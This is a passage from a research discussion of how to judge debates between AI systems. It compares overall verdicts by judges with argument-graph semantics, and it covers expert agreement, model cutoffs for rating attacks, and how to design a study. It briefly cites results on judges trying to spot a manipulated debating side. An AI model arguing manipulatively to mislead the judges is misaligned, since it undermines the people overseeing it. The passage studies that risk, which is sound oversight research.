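In both October studies, judges read a whole debate and gave an overall verdict. Some errors should disappear if judges instead assessed individual attacks and a semantics computed the winner. Repeating an objection at greater length wouldn't make it count more, and judges wouldn't have to remember in the last round whether an early objection had been answered.

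Other judging errors would become errors in the graph. A fallacy can make a bad objection look successful, which adds an attack that shouldn't be there. Jargon can do the same for a reply that doesn't answer the objection. A judge who believes that supersonic airliners never existed may reject a sound objection that mentions one, and the semantics would then be applied to a graph that is missing that attack.

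Even experts disagree about which statements attack or support each other. Pireaud and colleagues had two experts annotate ten debates and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The experts' agreement was 0.90 on dividing the text into statements but only 0.61 on identifying the relations between them. The best of four language models scored 0.44 against the experts on relations, and the others scored between 0.23 and 0.30. Stronger models might do better, but someone would still have to decide which graph is correct.

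Misra and colleagues' results show why a semantics with yes-or-no attacks may be less stable than their formula. The six models gave broadly similar patterns of attack strengths, but in one debate their graphs looked quite different when only attacks rated above 0.6 were kept. Grounded semantics needs a cutoff like this to turn ratings into yes-or-no attacks, so two models that rate the same attack 0.59 and 0.61 could produce different winners.

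A graph makes errors easier to find, because someone can check the attack that decided the debate. Liu and colleagues' results give some reason to ask narrower questions. People who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other explanations. These people may have been more careful readers, so it would take an experiment to show that directing a judge's attention to the evidence helps.

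No published study seems to compare the last-unrefuted rule with a semantics on the same AI debates. Such a comparison would need questions with known answers and debates with several branches, since the two rules always agree on a single chain. The debaters could argue one line first and then the other branches. The same judge would assess each attack, and the researchers would apply both rules to those judgments.

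Only debates where the rules give different winners would help show which rule is more accurate. Suppose this happens in a quarter of debates, as it does in the Bali tree when both sides choose their attacks at random, and grounded semantics is right in 70 percent of those cases. A study would then need about 190 debates in total for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in accuracy at the usual 5 percent significance level.
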